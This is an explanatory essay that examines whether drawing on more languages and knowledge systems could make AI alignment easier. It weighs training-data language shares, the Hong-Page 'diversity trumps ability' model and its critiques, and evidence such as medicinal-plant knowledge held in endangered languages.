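# Could diverse languages and knowledge systems make AI alignment easier?

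## The argument and what it assumes

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act on the goals and values it should have. The technical part is getting the system to pursue a given goal rather than a substitute that looked like it during training. The other part is deciding which goals and values the system should have. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) describes AI safety efforts as focused mainly on English or on one language at a time, and warns that this leads to safety flaws in other languages.

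Some people argue that alignment is hard partly because so little of humanity takes part in it, and that drawing on more of the world's languages and knowledge systems would make it easier. A knowledge system, such as Polynesian navigation or laboratory physics, is a community's body of knowledge together with its ways of gaining, testing and passing it on.

The argument contains two claims that its supporters often treat as one. Claim A is that a more varied set of people and traditions would find better alignment methods. Claim B is that a model trained on more varied text would learn human values better. Either could be true without the other. Researchers from forty countries could develop an excellent method and try it only on an English-language model, and a dozen graduates of the same university could decide how to train a model on text in every written language.

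### The steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Alignment is an unsolved problem, and solving it means searching among many possible methods.
2. A group whose members represent a problem and search for solutions in different ways does better than a group of similar people.
3. People from different languages and knowledge systems differ in those ways.
4. Some of their traditions also hold ideas that alignment researchers need and lack.
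5. When people judge independently and differently, their errors partly correct one another.
6. So a more varied set of people and traditions would find better alignment methods (claim A).
7. A model takes up values from the text and the human ratings it learns from.
8. That material comes mostly from English and from a few cultures.
9. Material from more languages and cultures would bring the model's values closer to humanity's.
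10. So a model trained on more varied text would learn human values better (claim B).
11. So AI would be easier to align if more languages and knowledge systems took part.

Some of these premises are easier to check than others. Premise 2 is supported by a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page proved under fairly demanding conditions. Premise 8 can be checked largely by counting. Premise 9 is harder to check because it treats "humanity's values" as a single target that a model can be closer to or further from. Gardels argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that no such target exists, because people have no universally agreed conception of the good life, so no universal model could fit them all. If Gardels is right, a model trained on every culture's moral writing could still have no answer for what to do when those cultures disagree.

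Claim A is the position of the AI researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, who has urged alignment researchers to draw on a wider range of philosophy. Claim B is more common in public debate. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs Mozilla Data Collective, a platform through which communities share language data on their own terms, told Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, that "the internet is not a representative space" and so nobody should expect it to produce a culturally representative system. *In the age of AI, human language diversity is more vital* (2025), a Manila Bulletin column by Anna Mae Yu Lamentillo, goes further. It argues that for AI to be robust and creative, "it needs exposure to this vast cognitive diversity", meaning the world's languages. Her example is evidentiality, the grammatical marking some languages use to show how a speaker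 knows something. She suggests that such structures could lead to breakthroughs in AI reasoning, though she cites no experiment in which they did.

A blog post, DemocracySpot's *The Hidden Risks of AI*, moves from claim A to claim B. It opens with evidence that diverse groups of people do better, citing mixed corporate boards, ethnically diverse research teams, and Wikipedia editors of differing politics. It then argues that, in the same way, "an AI trained on diverse linguistic data offers a broader perspective". The analogy is loose. People in a group discuss proposals and change them when someone objects, but no such discussion takes place while a model trains on text. Training fits one set of numbers to all the text together, and where two traditions disagree, the model learns that both opinions occur, in what settings, and roughly how often. So even overwhelming evidence for premise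 2 would not prove claim B, which needs evidence of its own.

### How a model learns

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The training procedure averages −log *p* over all the tokens and adjusts the model to lower that average. The formula doesn't include any measure of whether a sentence is true, decent or widely believed. Every token counts equally, so a language's weight in the average is its share of the tokens, whether that is 90% or 0.1%.

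*Measuring the Machine* (2026) bases premise 7 on the claim that language models "probabilistically reflect values present in their training data". That seems right as a description of pretraining, but it is less precise than it sounds. Text contains values its writers hold, values they condemn and values they give to villains in novels. A model that predicts all of it well has learned a great deal about what people value, but which of those values it acts on depends heavily on what comes after pretraining.

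Developers then use examples, ratings and tasks to shape how the model behaves, a stage called post-training. Preference ratings bear most directly on values. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on many such choices to give each answer a score, *r*, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when *a* leads by 2 points. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization, a later technique, omits the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the rated pairs.

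The basic version of either technique combines all the raters' preferences into one standard. If half of them firmly prefer *a* and the other half firmly prefer *b*, the two get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that early work with these techniques often took a Western cultural perspective. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that tuning a model to one set of preferences can have unintended effects on users with different values. Claim B therefore has to cover the ratings as well as the text. If a developer added a hundred languages to pretraining but kept the same pool of raters, the model could end up able to describe many moralities while still following only one.

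### How much of the text is English

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that Google, Meta, Hugging Face and others have used to build training datasets. Common Crawl acknowledges that its collection contains too much English, and in December 2024 it launched a project to recruit speakers of other languages. In the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages and Arabic of 0.65%, slightly less than Persian, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). A separate survey of whole websites put English at 49.6% that month. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* similarly estimates that English accounts for "nearly half" of web addresses. Mortazavi and colleagues caution that neither the crawl nor the website survey counts tokens.

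Neither one shows what models learn from, since developers filter and reweight the crawl, and few publish the resulting mix. Takase and Honda (2026) estimate that mix in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They took pretrained models that had not been post-trained, had each one generate 100,000 passages from only a start-of-text marker, and ran a language classifier over the output. This assumes that a model with no prompt produces languages in roughly the same proportions as in its training data.

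| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | All languages outside the crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

The last column covers Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and several thousand other languages. To test the method, Takase and Honda applied it to Llama 2, whose language mix Meta did publish, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 between the estimated and real distributions. Rank correlation measures whether the languages are in the right order, with little bearing on the exact percentages, so the decimals in the table may not be reliable. The models are also small (4 to 8 billion parameters) and date from 2024 and 2025, so the mix in the newest systems may differ. With those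 caveats, English makes up about two fifths of the crawled web and probably between 70% and 95% of the models' training text. The web's imbalance explains only part of that share, and the rest comes from developers' choices. Russian, for example, drops from nearly a tenth of the crawl to around 1% or less of the training text.

For most languages the shortage starts earlier. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how web pages become a training set. Software extracts the text, a classifier guesses each document's language, and further steps remove near-duplicates and low-quality pages. If the classifier has no label for a language, documents in that language are discarded or labeled as another. Common classifiers cover between 100 and 200 languages, while the one used for *FineWeb2* covers 1,880. Even a label does not guarantee usable text. For Swahili, the best results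 came from discarding almost 65% of the documents that the classifier had marked as Swahili. Nearly a hundred web crawls yielded text in just over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so one of the broadest open collections has nothing in roughly 6,000 of them.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted models instead of text. Of 6,003 languages with at least some documented vocabulary, 2,171 had no model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Even widely spoken languages can have few models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models, while Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These counts reflect where developers have put in effort, and a listed model may work badly. Premise 8 appears to hold on any of these measures.

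### Three kinds of diversity

"Diversity" has several meanings in this debate, and each step of the argument relies on a particular one. Cognitive diversity refers to differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Identity diversity refers to differences in language, culture, ethnicity, gender or background. Value diversity refers to differences in which outcomes people want or think are right.

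Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that can talk with patients about terminal illness. It hires two engineers, one who grew up in Nairobi speaking Swahili and one who grew up in Helsinki speaking Finnish. They took the same master's degree, and both propose collecting preference ratings and tuning the model on them, so their different identities hardly affect how they approach the problem. They may still disagree about whether the patient should hear the diagnosis before the family does, which is a difference in values that skill at tuning won't remove. Now suppose the Finnish engineer's sister, a nurse, joins the team. She shares her sibling's language, upbringing and belief that the patient should be told first, but she works differently from both engineers. She would begin by sitting on the ward and writing down where such conversations go wrong.

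Premise 2 is about cognitive diversity, but institutions can mostly see and recruit for identity diversity. Premise 3 links the two. The link may well hold in many cases, since people who grow up with different languages and institutions learn different things, but it is an empirical claim that supporters tend to assume without checking. DemocracySpot's evidence about boards and research teams concerns gender and ethnicity, while its explanation relies on varied perspectives and tools. Lamentillo makes the same assumption when she calls a variety of languages "cognitive diversity". Value diversity is distinct from both. It can be a drawback for claim A, because people who want different outcomes will not agree on which method is "better", but for claim B it is what the model should learn.

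### What "easier" could mean

Claim A is that diverse languages and knowledge systems could make a method for alignment easier to find. The test is whether varied teams solve more problems, or solve them sooner.

It could also become easier for a model to learn what people value, as claim B says. Testing this would mean checking whether the model predicts the judgements of people it used to misread and, separately, whether it acts on those judgements. Takase and Honda found that models' scores on quizzes about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing power used on Japanese text. This is evidence that more Japanese text gives a model more knowledge of Japan, but it doesn't show whether the model would weigh a moral question as people in Japan do.

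Diversity could also make it easier to win acceptance for the result. People may reject even a system that works well because they had no part in deciding its purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Digital sovereignty means breaking the Western monopoly on AI meaning* calls the gap between languages an "alignment failure" because the communities that AI systems now serve never defined the systems' purpose. Acceptance need not accompany the other two gains, since a community might accept a mediocre system that it helped to write and reject an excellent one from abroad.

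Including more languages can also make alignment harder, at least at first. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* says that nobody can yet test AI systematically for safety in most languages with little data. It sets out a sequence of steps for each of them, from recognising the script, through following instructions, to full alignment and monitoring. Each added language therefore brings more work. That work may be well worth doing, and it may expose faults that English testing missed, but it has to be weighed against any effort that diversity saves.

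### Fairness is a separate claim

Many people who want AI to work in more languages do not claim that this would make alignment easier. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from September 2026 whose partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, aims to let 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language within five years. It argues for wider access because farmers, students and health workers lose out when the tools do not work for them. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that the work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now". *Diversity and Language Technology* (2023) makes the related argument that biased language technology can do epistemic injustice to whole language communities, which means wronging them by discounting them as knowers.

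Arguments like these do not depend on claims A and B. If varied teams found no better methods, a Malawian woman in labour would still be owed a system that understands what she says. Likewise, proof that inclusion speeds up alignment would not show that anyone has a right to be included.

Making alignment fair across languages raises the question of whose usage counts. In the *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*, the philosophers Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto (2026) ask developers to align models separately for each language, based on how ordinary speakers use their words, because models trained mainly in English may treat English usage as authoritative everywhere. In the comments beneath the statement, an AI agent posting as Aheng objected that this gives authority to the majority within each language and flattens dialects just as English flattens smaller languages.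 Contesi replied that speakers differ in expertise, so attending to ordinary usage need not mean following the majority, and that a language deserves more respect than one user's idiosyncrasies. This does not fully answer the objection, since a dialect is more than one user's idiosyncrasy.

Fairness can conflict with claim B, which implies that more text from more communities is better. Lewis-Jong objects partly because AI developers took such text from the web without explicit consent, and a community that controls its own data may decide not to share it. Occhini and colleagues, who rank languages by how ready they are for AI development, say that a language's high rank does not mean its speakers want AI development.

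## When a varied group finds better solutions than the best individuals

The best-known support for premise 2 is a mathematical model that Hong and Page published in 2004. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, introduces the model with a hiring decision. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, and all prove capable, scoring between 60% and 90%. It can hire 20 high scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. Hong and Page found conditions under which the random 20 do better, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity.

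If the result carried over to alignment, it would support a strong form of claim A, that researchers from other traditions could help even if each of them were worse at the work than the people already doing it. Others have drawn similar conclusions in public policy. For example, supporters of diversity in the US armed forces cited the result in a brief to the Supreme Court.

### How a group gets stuck

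In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions and a value function, which gives each solution a score. The solutions might be designs for a petrol engine, with fuel efficiency as the score. Nobody can examine all the designs, so each solver starts with one and looks for improvements.

A solver has a perspective, which is a way of representing solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing what to look at next. An engineer who sees an engine as a list of parts might try changing one part at a time. A colleague who sees it as a flow of heat might look for places where heat escapes, and so consider designs that differ in a dozen parts. Each engineer moves to a new design if it scores higher than the current one, and stops when they can find nothing better using their heuristic. The design they stop at is a local optimum for them, but it may be far from the best design, and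 the other engineer may see at once how to improve it. Hong and Page measured a solver's ability as the average score of the solutions it stops at, across all possible starting points.

When one member of a group improves a solution, everyone can continue from the improved version, so the group gets stuck only at solutions that no member can improve. A newcomer helps by improving some of those solutions. A newcomer who gets stuck at all the same solutions as the others doesn't help in this way, however good the newcomer's average result when working alone.

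### The simulation

Hong and Page put 2,000 solutions on a circle and gave each a random score between 0 and 100. All the solvers represented the problem in the same way and differed only in their heuristics, which were ordered lists of three different distances, each from 1 to 12 places ahead. This makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver at point 194 with the list (1, 4, 11) checks point 195, then 198, then 205, until it finds a higher score. It then moves to that point and continues through the list from there. It stops when none of the three distances leads to a higher score.

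Hong and Page ranked the solvers and formed one group from the ten best and another from ten chosen at random. The members worked in relay. Each searched until it was stuck and handed its solution to the next, and they went round until nobody could improve it. They also tried larger groups and a longer reach, with these average scores over 50 trials:

| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
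| Ten solvers, looking up to 12 places ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, looking up to 12 places ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, looking up to 20 places ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In one run that Hong and Page describe, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 alone and 93.2 as a group, while ten random solvers averaged 85.6 alone and 94.7 as a group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 different circles, and the random group beat the best solvers 97.6% of the time.

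A group that checks more distances has fewer dead ends. A point is a dead end for a solver if it scores higher than the three points the solver checks from it. Since the scores are random, the point has a 1/4 chance of being the highest of the four. For a group whose members together check *c* different distances, the chance is 1/(*c* + 1). Nine random solvers check about 11 of the 12 distances on average, so roughly one point in twelve is a dead end for them.

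The best solvers overlap much more, because only a few distances work well on any one circle. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers for each of ten circles. On one circle, all nine use the distances 4 and 12. On each circle, the nine best solvers together use between four and seven different distances, so they reach a dead end at roughly one point in five to one in eight. The random group finds better solutions because it checks more places.

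### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. (Page's diversity prediction theorem is a separate result, about averaging people's estimates.) Nearly everything in it depends on the assumptions:

- All solvers share one value function, and exactly one solution is best.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and running the same solver again from its stopping place changes nothing.
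- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one start.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool moves on from it.
- One solver has a higher average than any other.

Suppose solvers are drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed. Then, with probability one, there are two numbers, *N*₁ and a larger *N*, such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best *N*₁ solvers from *N* separate draws.

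The proof has two parts. First, a large enough random group will almost certainly contain every solver in the pool. Some member can then improve on any imperfect solution the group reaches, so the group always ends at the best solution. Second, if *N* is large enough, the *N* draws will include at least *N*₁ copies of the top solver. The "best *N*₁" are then all the same solver, which fails to reach the best solution from some starting points.

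*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three solvers and four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting state, and where each pair ends up when its members take turns.

| Start (score) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
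| *a* (0.25) | *b* | *a* | *b* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| *b* (0.50) | *b* | *c* | *b* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| *c* (0.75) | *d* | *c* | *c* | *d* | *d* | *c* |
| *d* (1.00) | *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Solver 1 is the best individual. Two copies of it still average 0.75, because both get stuck at *b*. Solver 2 is weaker, but it can move on from *b*. Starting from *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves to *c*, and solver 1 moves to *d*. Together, solvers 1 and 2 reach *d* from every start.

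Solver 3 has the same average as solver 2 and also differs from solver 1, but it adds nothing to solver 1 because it also gets stuck at *b*. Difference helps only when one solver can continue from where the other stops.

Romaniega writes that in this example a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it, but this is wrong if performance is measured by average score, as it is in the theorem. Solvers 2 and 3, the two weaker ones, together average 0.81, which is more than any number of copies of solver 1 can achieve. However, they find *d* itself from only one of the four starting points, while solver 1 finds it from two. Which team is better depends on how much a near miss is worth. In alignment, nobody knows this for certain. A method that almost works might prevent most of the harm, or it might fail in exactly the cases that matter.

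### Thompson's objections

The mathematician Abigail Thompson made the most influential criticism of the model in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), arguing that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. These assumptions guarantee that the whole pool of solvers working together always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails, even when working with any number of copies of itself, so the whole pool must do better. Romaniega agrees, and adds that the assumptions imply too much. If they held, a large enough random group would always find the best solution, and all its members would accept it. This seems implausible for any real committee, especially one working on alignment.

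Thompson illustrates the random draws with a die. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty rolls choose the random group, which will almost certainly include all six solvers (the chance of missing one is below 1 in 1,000). Another 10,000 rolls produce a crowd, and the best fifty in it will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1. The theorem compares these two groups. An employer with six applicants can hire each of them only once, and the theorem doesn't show how a group of three of them would perform.

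The proof also assumes that several copies of a solver achieve no more than one copy. It would fail if copies could divide the work, or if a solver did better with more time. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would probably share out the walls. Romaniega adds that, under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no better at a very hard problem than one. Romaniega also offers a rival theorem, without copies, in which ability beats diversity.

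Part of this objection does not apply to AI agents. Developers can copy an agent as often as they like, so a team of fifty identical solvers is no longer absurd. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. A developer can also give them separate parts of a problem. A hundred copies of the best model may therefore do much better than one, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a mixed team of models to beat those hundred copies. A fair experiment would give both teams the same computing budget and let the copies divide the work.

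The theorem also contained an error. Thompson found a counterexample in which two imperfect solutions, *b* and *c*, have the same score. One solver exchanges *b* for *c*, another exchanges *c* for *b*, and neither makes progress. Assuming that no two solutions have equal scores fixes this. Hong and Page thought that this assumption would usually also guarantee a single best solver, but Romaniega shows that two solvers can still tie for best. In Romaniega's example, the tied solvers together always reach the best solution, so no random group can beat them.

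The theorem also doesn't apply to the simulation. It assumes that somebody can always find an improvement, which is almost never true on Hong and Page's circle. Thompson explains that everyone gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest point is within reach ahead of it. When solvers can see 20 places ahead, the highest point is within reach about 1% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't support the simulation's result, which Grim and colleagues treat as the main one.

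### Was it diversity or randomness?

Thompson separately objected to the simulation, in which Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by comparing their lists of distances position by position. If diversity explained the random group's success, Thompson reasoned, a maximally diverse group should do better still. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson attributed the benefit to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Thompson also objected to the word "diversity", because one could call the same measure "hostility" and advise employers to hire people who dislike each other.

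Thompson's test shows that the measure was poor. The measure gives the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) the maximum diversity because no position matches. Yet both solvers check the same three distances, so they get stuck at the same points. A group could have a perfect diversity score and still contain many solvers who can't help one another. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different distances as possible, and those groups clearly beat the random ones.

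Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, developed this reply in a 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. He argued that on some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly outperform random ones. This seems right for the simulation, and it also answers the complaint about hostility. Coverage deserves to be called diversity because it explains how the group escapes dead ends, which mutual dislike would not explain.

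According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that Thompson's criticisms do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. That depends on what the theorist claims. The simulation supports the claim that a varied group can sometimes beat a group of top performers. But Page also advised employers who are choosing two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants not simply to take those with the highest scores. Neither the theorem nor the simulation is enough to support that as general advice, since employers don't know whether their problem resembles the circle of random numbers used in the simulation.

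### When the best performers do better

On Hong and Page's circle, knowing the score of one point doesn't help predict the score of the next. Many real problems are smoother, in that similar solutions get similar scores. If an oven bakes good bread at 220 degrees, it will probably bake decent bread at 222.

Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother by giving random scores to only some of its points and joining them with straight lines. They call the average distance between these points the smoothing factor. Random groups of nine did better than the nine best solvers when the factor was below 4, but the best solvers did slightly better when it was above 4. At a factor of 6, the best solvers averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random groups averaged 0.756.

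Smoothing also changes what it means to be one of the best solvers. On a fully random circle, a solver ranks high mostly through luck, because its distances happen to suit that one set of numbers. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper, Grim, Singer and colleagues correlated solvers' results on one circle with their results on another of the same smoothness. The correlation was 0.16 with no smoothing, 0.89 at a smoothing factor of 1, and 0.98 at a factor of 3. From this they suggest that diversity trumps ability only where the ability is doubtful.

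Their figures only partly support this. At a factor of 2 or 3, the best solvers' skill carries over almost perfectly to new problems, yet the random groups still do better. Grim and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds match only roughly. A safer conclusion is that varied groups can outperform real experts, but on a narrower range of problems than the original simulation suggested.

Other changes to the model restore the advantage of variety. At a smoothing factor of 8, groups of the best solvers win when the longest available distance is 12 places, but random groups win when it is 24. As a rough rule, Grim and colleagues found that random groups do better once the longest distance is at least three times the smoothing factor. If the distances stand for the methods available to a field, variety helps more in fields with more methods. Variety also helps more in larger groups, while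 the best performers have more of an advantage in groups of three.

How well a group does also depends on how its members work together. In a relay, members search one after another. In a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, and the group continues from the best result. Hong and Page thought that their results did not depend on this choice, but Grim and colleagues found that tournaments strongly favour varied groups. They also found that in tournaments with nine-member groups, any mixture of top performers and random solvers beat a group made up entirely of either, and groups with three or four top performers did better than those with more.

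This result about mixed groups is closer to claim A than the original comparison is, because the usual proposal is to add people who work differently, not to replace alignment researchers with a random sample of humanity. In this model at least, a few such additions improve a team of top performers.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving*, argued that Hong and Page's model of problem solving is too simple to explore the trade-off between diversity and ability, and built a version in which ability plays a meaningful part. In an earlier conference paper, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, they concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the existing models give no reliable evidence of when.

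This is a concern because Hong and Page's solvers differed little in ability. In the run they describe, the best of the 1,320 solvers averaged 87.3 and the worst averaged 84.3. Replacing the best solvers with average ones lowers a group's average ability very little, so even a small benefit from variety outweighs the loss. In a field where the best researchers are many times more productive than the average, the loss from the same replacement could be large.

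It is hard to say which of these settings alignment resembles. Some of the work looks smooth, since small changes to how a developer tunes a model on preference ratings often have small effects, and people with long experience of tuning probably do best at it. Finding a way to tell what goals a model really has looks more rugged, because an idea that is nearly right may achieve nothing until someone adds the missing piece. The case for variety seems stronger there, though that is a judgement about the problem that the simulation can't confirm.

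### What happens when solvers want different things

The theorem's most important assumption for alignment is that everyone shares the same value function, meaning that they score outcomes the same way. Two engineers who disagree about how to make an engine efficient can build both designs and measure how much fuel each uses. People who disagree about what an AI system should do cannot settle it with a test like this, because they disagree about how to score the results. Romaniega notes that standard political philosophy does not assume that everyone scores outcomes alike.

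Without the assumption that all solvers rank the states the same way, a search may never finish. For example, a solver 4 could agree with the others that *d* is the best of the four states and *a* is the worst, but rank *b* above *c*. It moves from *c* to *b* and stays put at every other state. If it works with solver 2 starting from *b*, solver 2 moves to *c*, solver 4 moves back to *b*, and this repeats forever. Each move is an improvement by the ranking of the solver that makes it.

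Solver 1 can help by moving the group from *c* to *d*, but only if its turn comes while the group is at *c*. Suppose the three solvers start from *a* and take turns in the order 1, 2, 4. Solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves to *c*, and solver 4 moves back to *b*. Solver 1 can't move from *b*, so solvers 2 and 4 repeat their moves in every later round. In the order 2, 1, 4, the group reaches *d* in the second round and stays there. All three solvers agree that *d* is the best state, but whether they reach it depends on the order in which they act. If solver 4 also preferred *b* to *d* and moved the group back from there, no order would work, because at every state at least one solver would move the group away.

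A real group would eventually vote, appoint a chair or run out of time. The outcome would then depend on how the search ended as well as on the members' skill, and voting can produce cycles of its own. The theorem does not help to choose a rule for ending the search. Adding people with new values to a team may therefore give it more ideas but make it less able to settle on one.

Solvers need to judge solutions accurately as well as share a value function. In the model they make no scoring errors, but alignment researchers may mistake a substitute goal for the intended one. A team that often makes this mistake will sometimes replace a good method with a worse one, and more varied proposals give it more opportunities to do so. Variety is therefore most useful to a team with reliable tests.

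Even so, people with different values can help each other search for solutions. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated scientists who score the same research approaches by different standards. Each approach is a series of choices between two options, and the value of one choice can depend on several others. For each small element of an approach, the program randomly decides, with a set probability, whether all the scientists give it the same score or split into camps that score it differently. The scientists then explore by changing one choice at a time, and learn about approaches others have tried.

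Under some conditions, the scientists were more satisfied with their results when they disagreed moderately than when they agreed completely. They did best when they told one another about everything they had tried, including what they thought worthless, because one scientist may need an approach that another rejects. Michelini and Osorio give an example from the history of photosynthesis research. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of photosynthesis in 1843 because he wanted to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with different aims adapted parts of existing models.

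However, the simulated scientists never have to agree. Each adopts her own approach, and Michelini and Osorio measure the community's success by how satisfied its members are, on average, by their own standards. The result is encouraging for AI systems that each community can adapt to its own values, but less so for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as what an AI should refuse to help anyone do.

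### From different minds to different backgrounds

The model does not include nationality, language or gender. Hong and Page thought it plausible that race, geography, gender and age influence how people see problems, but they warned against applying their result to identity diversity too quickly. Even when people with different identities also approach problems differently, they wrote, their groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less trust and respect among members. The simulation leaves out these problems, and every solver receives the previous solver's solution intact and continues from there.

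Studies of real people have mixed results. *The Diversity Gap*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reports that quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves a group's knowledge, but often find no effect, and some find a negative one. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* describes work by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett, who point out that people from similar backgrounds can differ considerably in how they think. Rather than counting nationalities, someone choosing a team would do better to find out where its current members get stuck and then look for people who can get further.

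Hong and Page describe a solver's perspective, meaning the way they represent a problem, as an "internal language" for encoding solutions. Two people can share a perspective without sharing a mother tongue, so this part of the model doesn't favour linguistic diversity in particular. Hong and Page also note that people with different perspectives may not understand each other's solutions, and they suggest that firms may want employees with similar perspectives and varied heuristics. For alignment, that would mean recruiting people who describe the problem in the same terms but try different ways of solving it, which is quite different from bringing in whole knowledge systems.

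Unlike real researchers, though, Hong and Page's solvers can't learn from one another. Hong and Page expected that solvers able to learn would have good reason to acquire new perspectives and heuristics. A researcher in London might learn a useful method by studying how Polynesian navigators check a course without instruments, even if nobody else on the team had ever left London.

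## What other languages and philosophical traditions offer alignment research

Studying another tradition helps a researcher only if that tradition contains something the researcher's own field lacks. Premise 4 is that other traditions contain something alignment research lacks. Nobody has tested that premise directly, but there is good evidence for the broader claim that speakers of some languages know things other people don't, and some of the best evidence comes from botany.

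### Knowledge recorded in only one language

In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte compared how speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea use medicinal plants. According to Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries*, they sorted the documented uses into 20 broad categories, such as digestive problems, infections and poisoning. More than three quarters of the 12,495 uses were recorded for only one language.

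Much of this knowledge may soon disappear. Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* reports that threatened languages held over 86% of the unique medicinal knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the plant species were threatened, so in many places the plants will probably outlast the languages.

"Unique" here means that a remedy was recorded for only one language. Neighbouring peoples may know the same remedy but never have been asked about it, because botanists have interviewed some peoples at length and others hardly at all. *Gitksan medicinal plants-cultural choice and efficacy*, a study of healing plants in British Columbia, found the records too patchy for any quantitative comparison between neighbouring cultures.

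Neighbouring language groups can also use many of the same medicinal plants. In *Standard medical ethnobotany of Kohistan, North Pakistan*, all the language groups surveyed used at least 63% of the medicinal species, though two groups can use the same plant for different illnesses. The Bateri, a minority there, reported the most uses. Knowledge can also survive a change of language, so *The forest of knowledge under global change*, a study of the Amazon, assumes that plant knowledge is lost with a language only in a worst-case scenario.

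Cámara-Leret and Bascompte worked from documented uses, which were probably often recorded in English or Spanish. A model's training text may therefore already include a remedy known to the speakers of only one language.

Medicinal plants are also a favourable case for the premise. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* describes Indigenous science as tied to particular places and built up over centuries or millennia. People who have lived beside a forest for that long are likely to know things about it that visitors don't. No community has centuries of experience with AI. If older traditions can help, they are more likely to help with problems that every society has faced, such as teaching newcomers to follow norms or making sure that people given power use it for its intended purpose.

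### What number words do for their speakers

A language might also help its speakers think in ways that others find difficult. Many findings of this kind are small or disputed, but one about number words has held up well. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. For *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues laid out spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. The participants were almost always right when the spools were lined up in view. When they had to remember the quantity, their answers were only approximate, and the errors grew with the number of spools.

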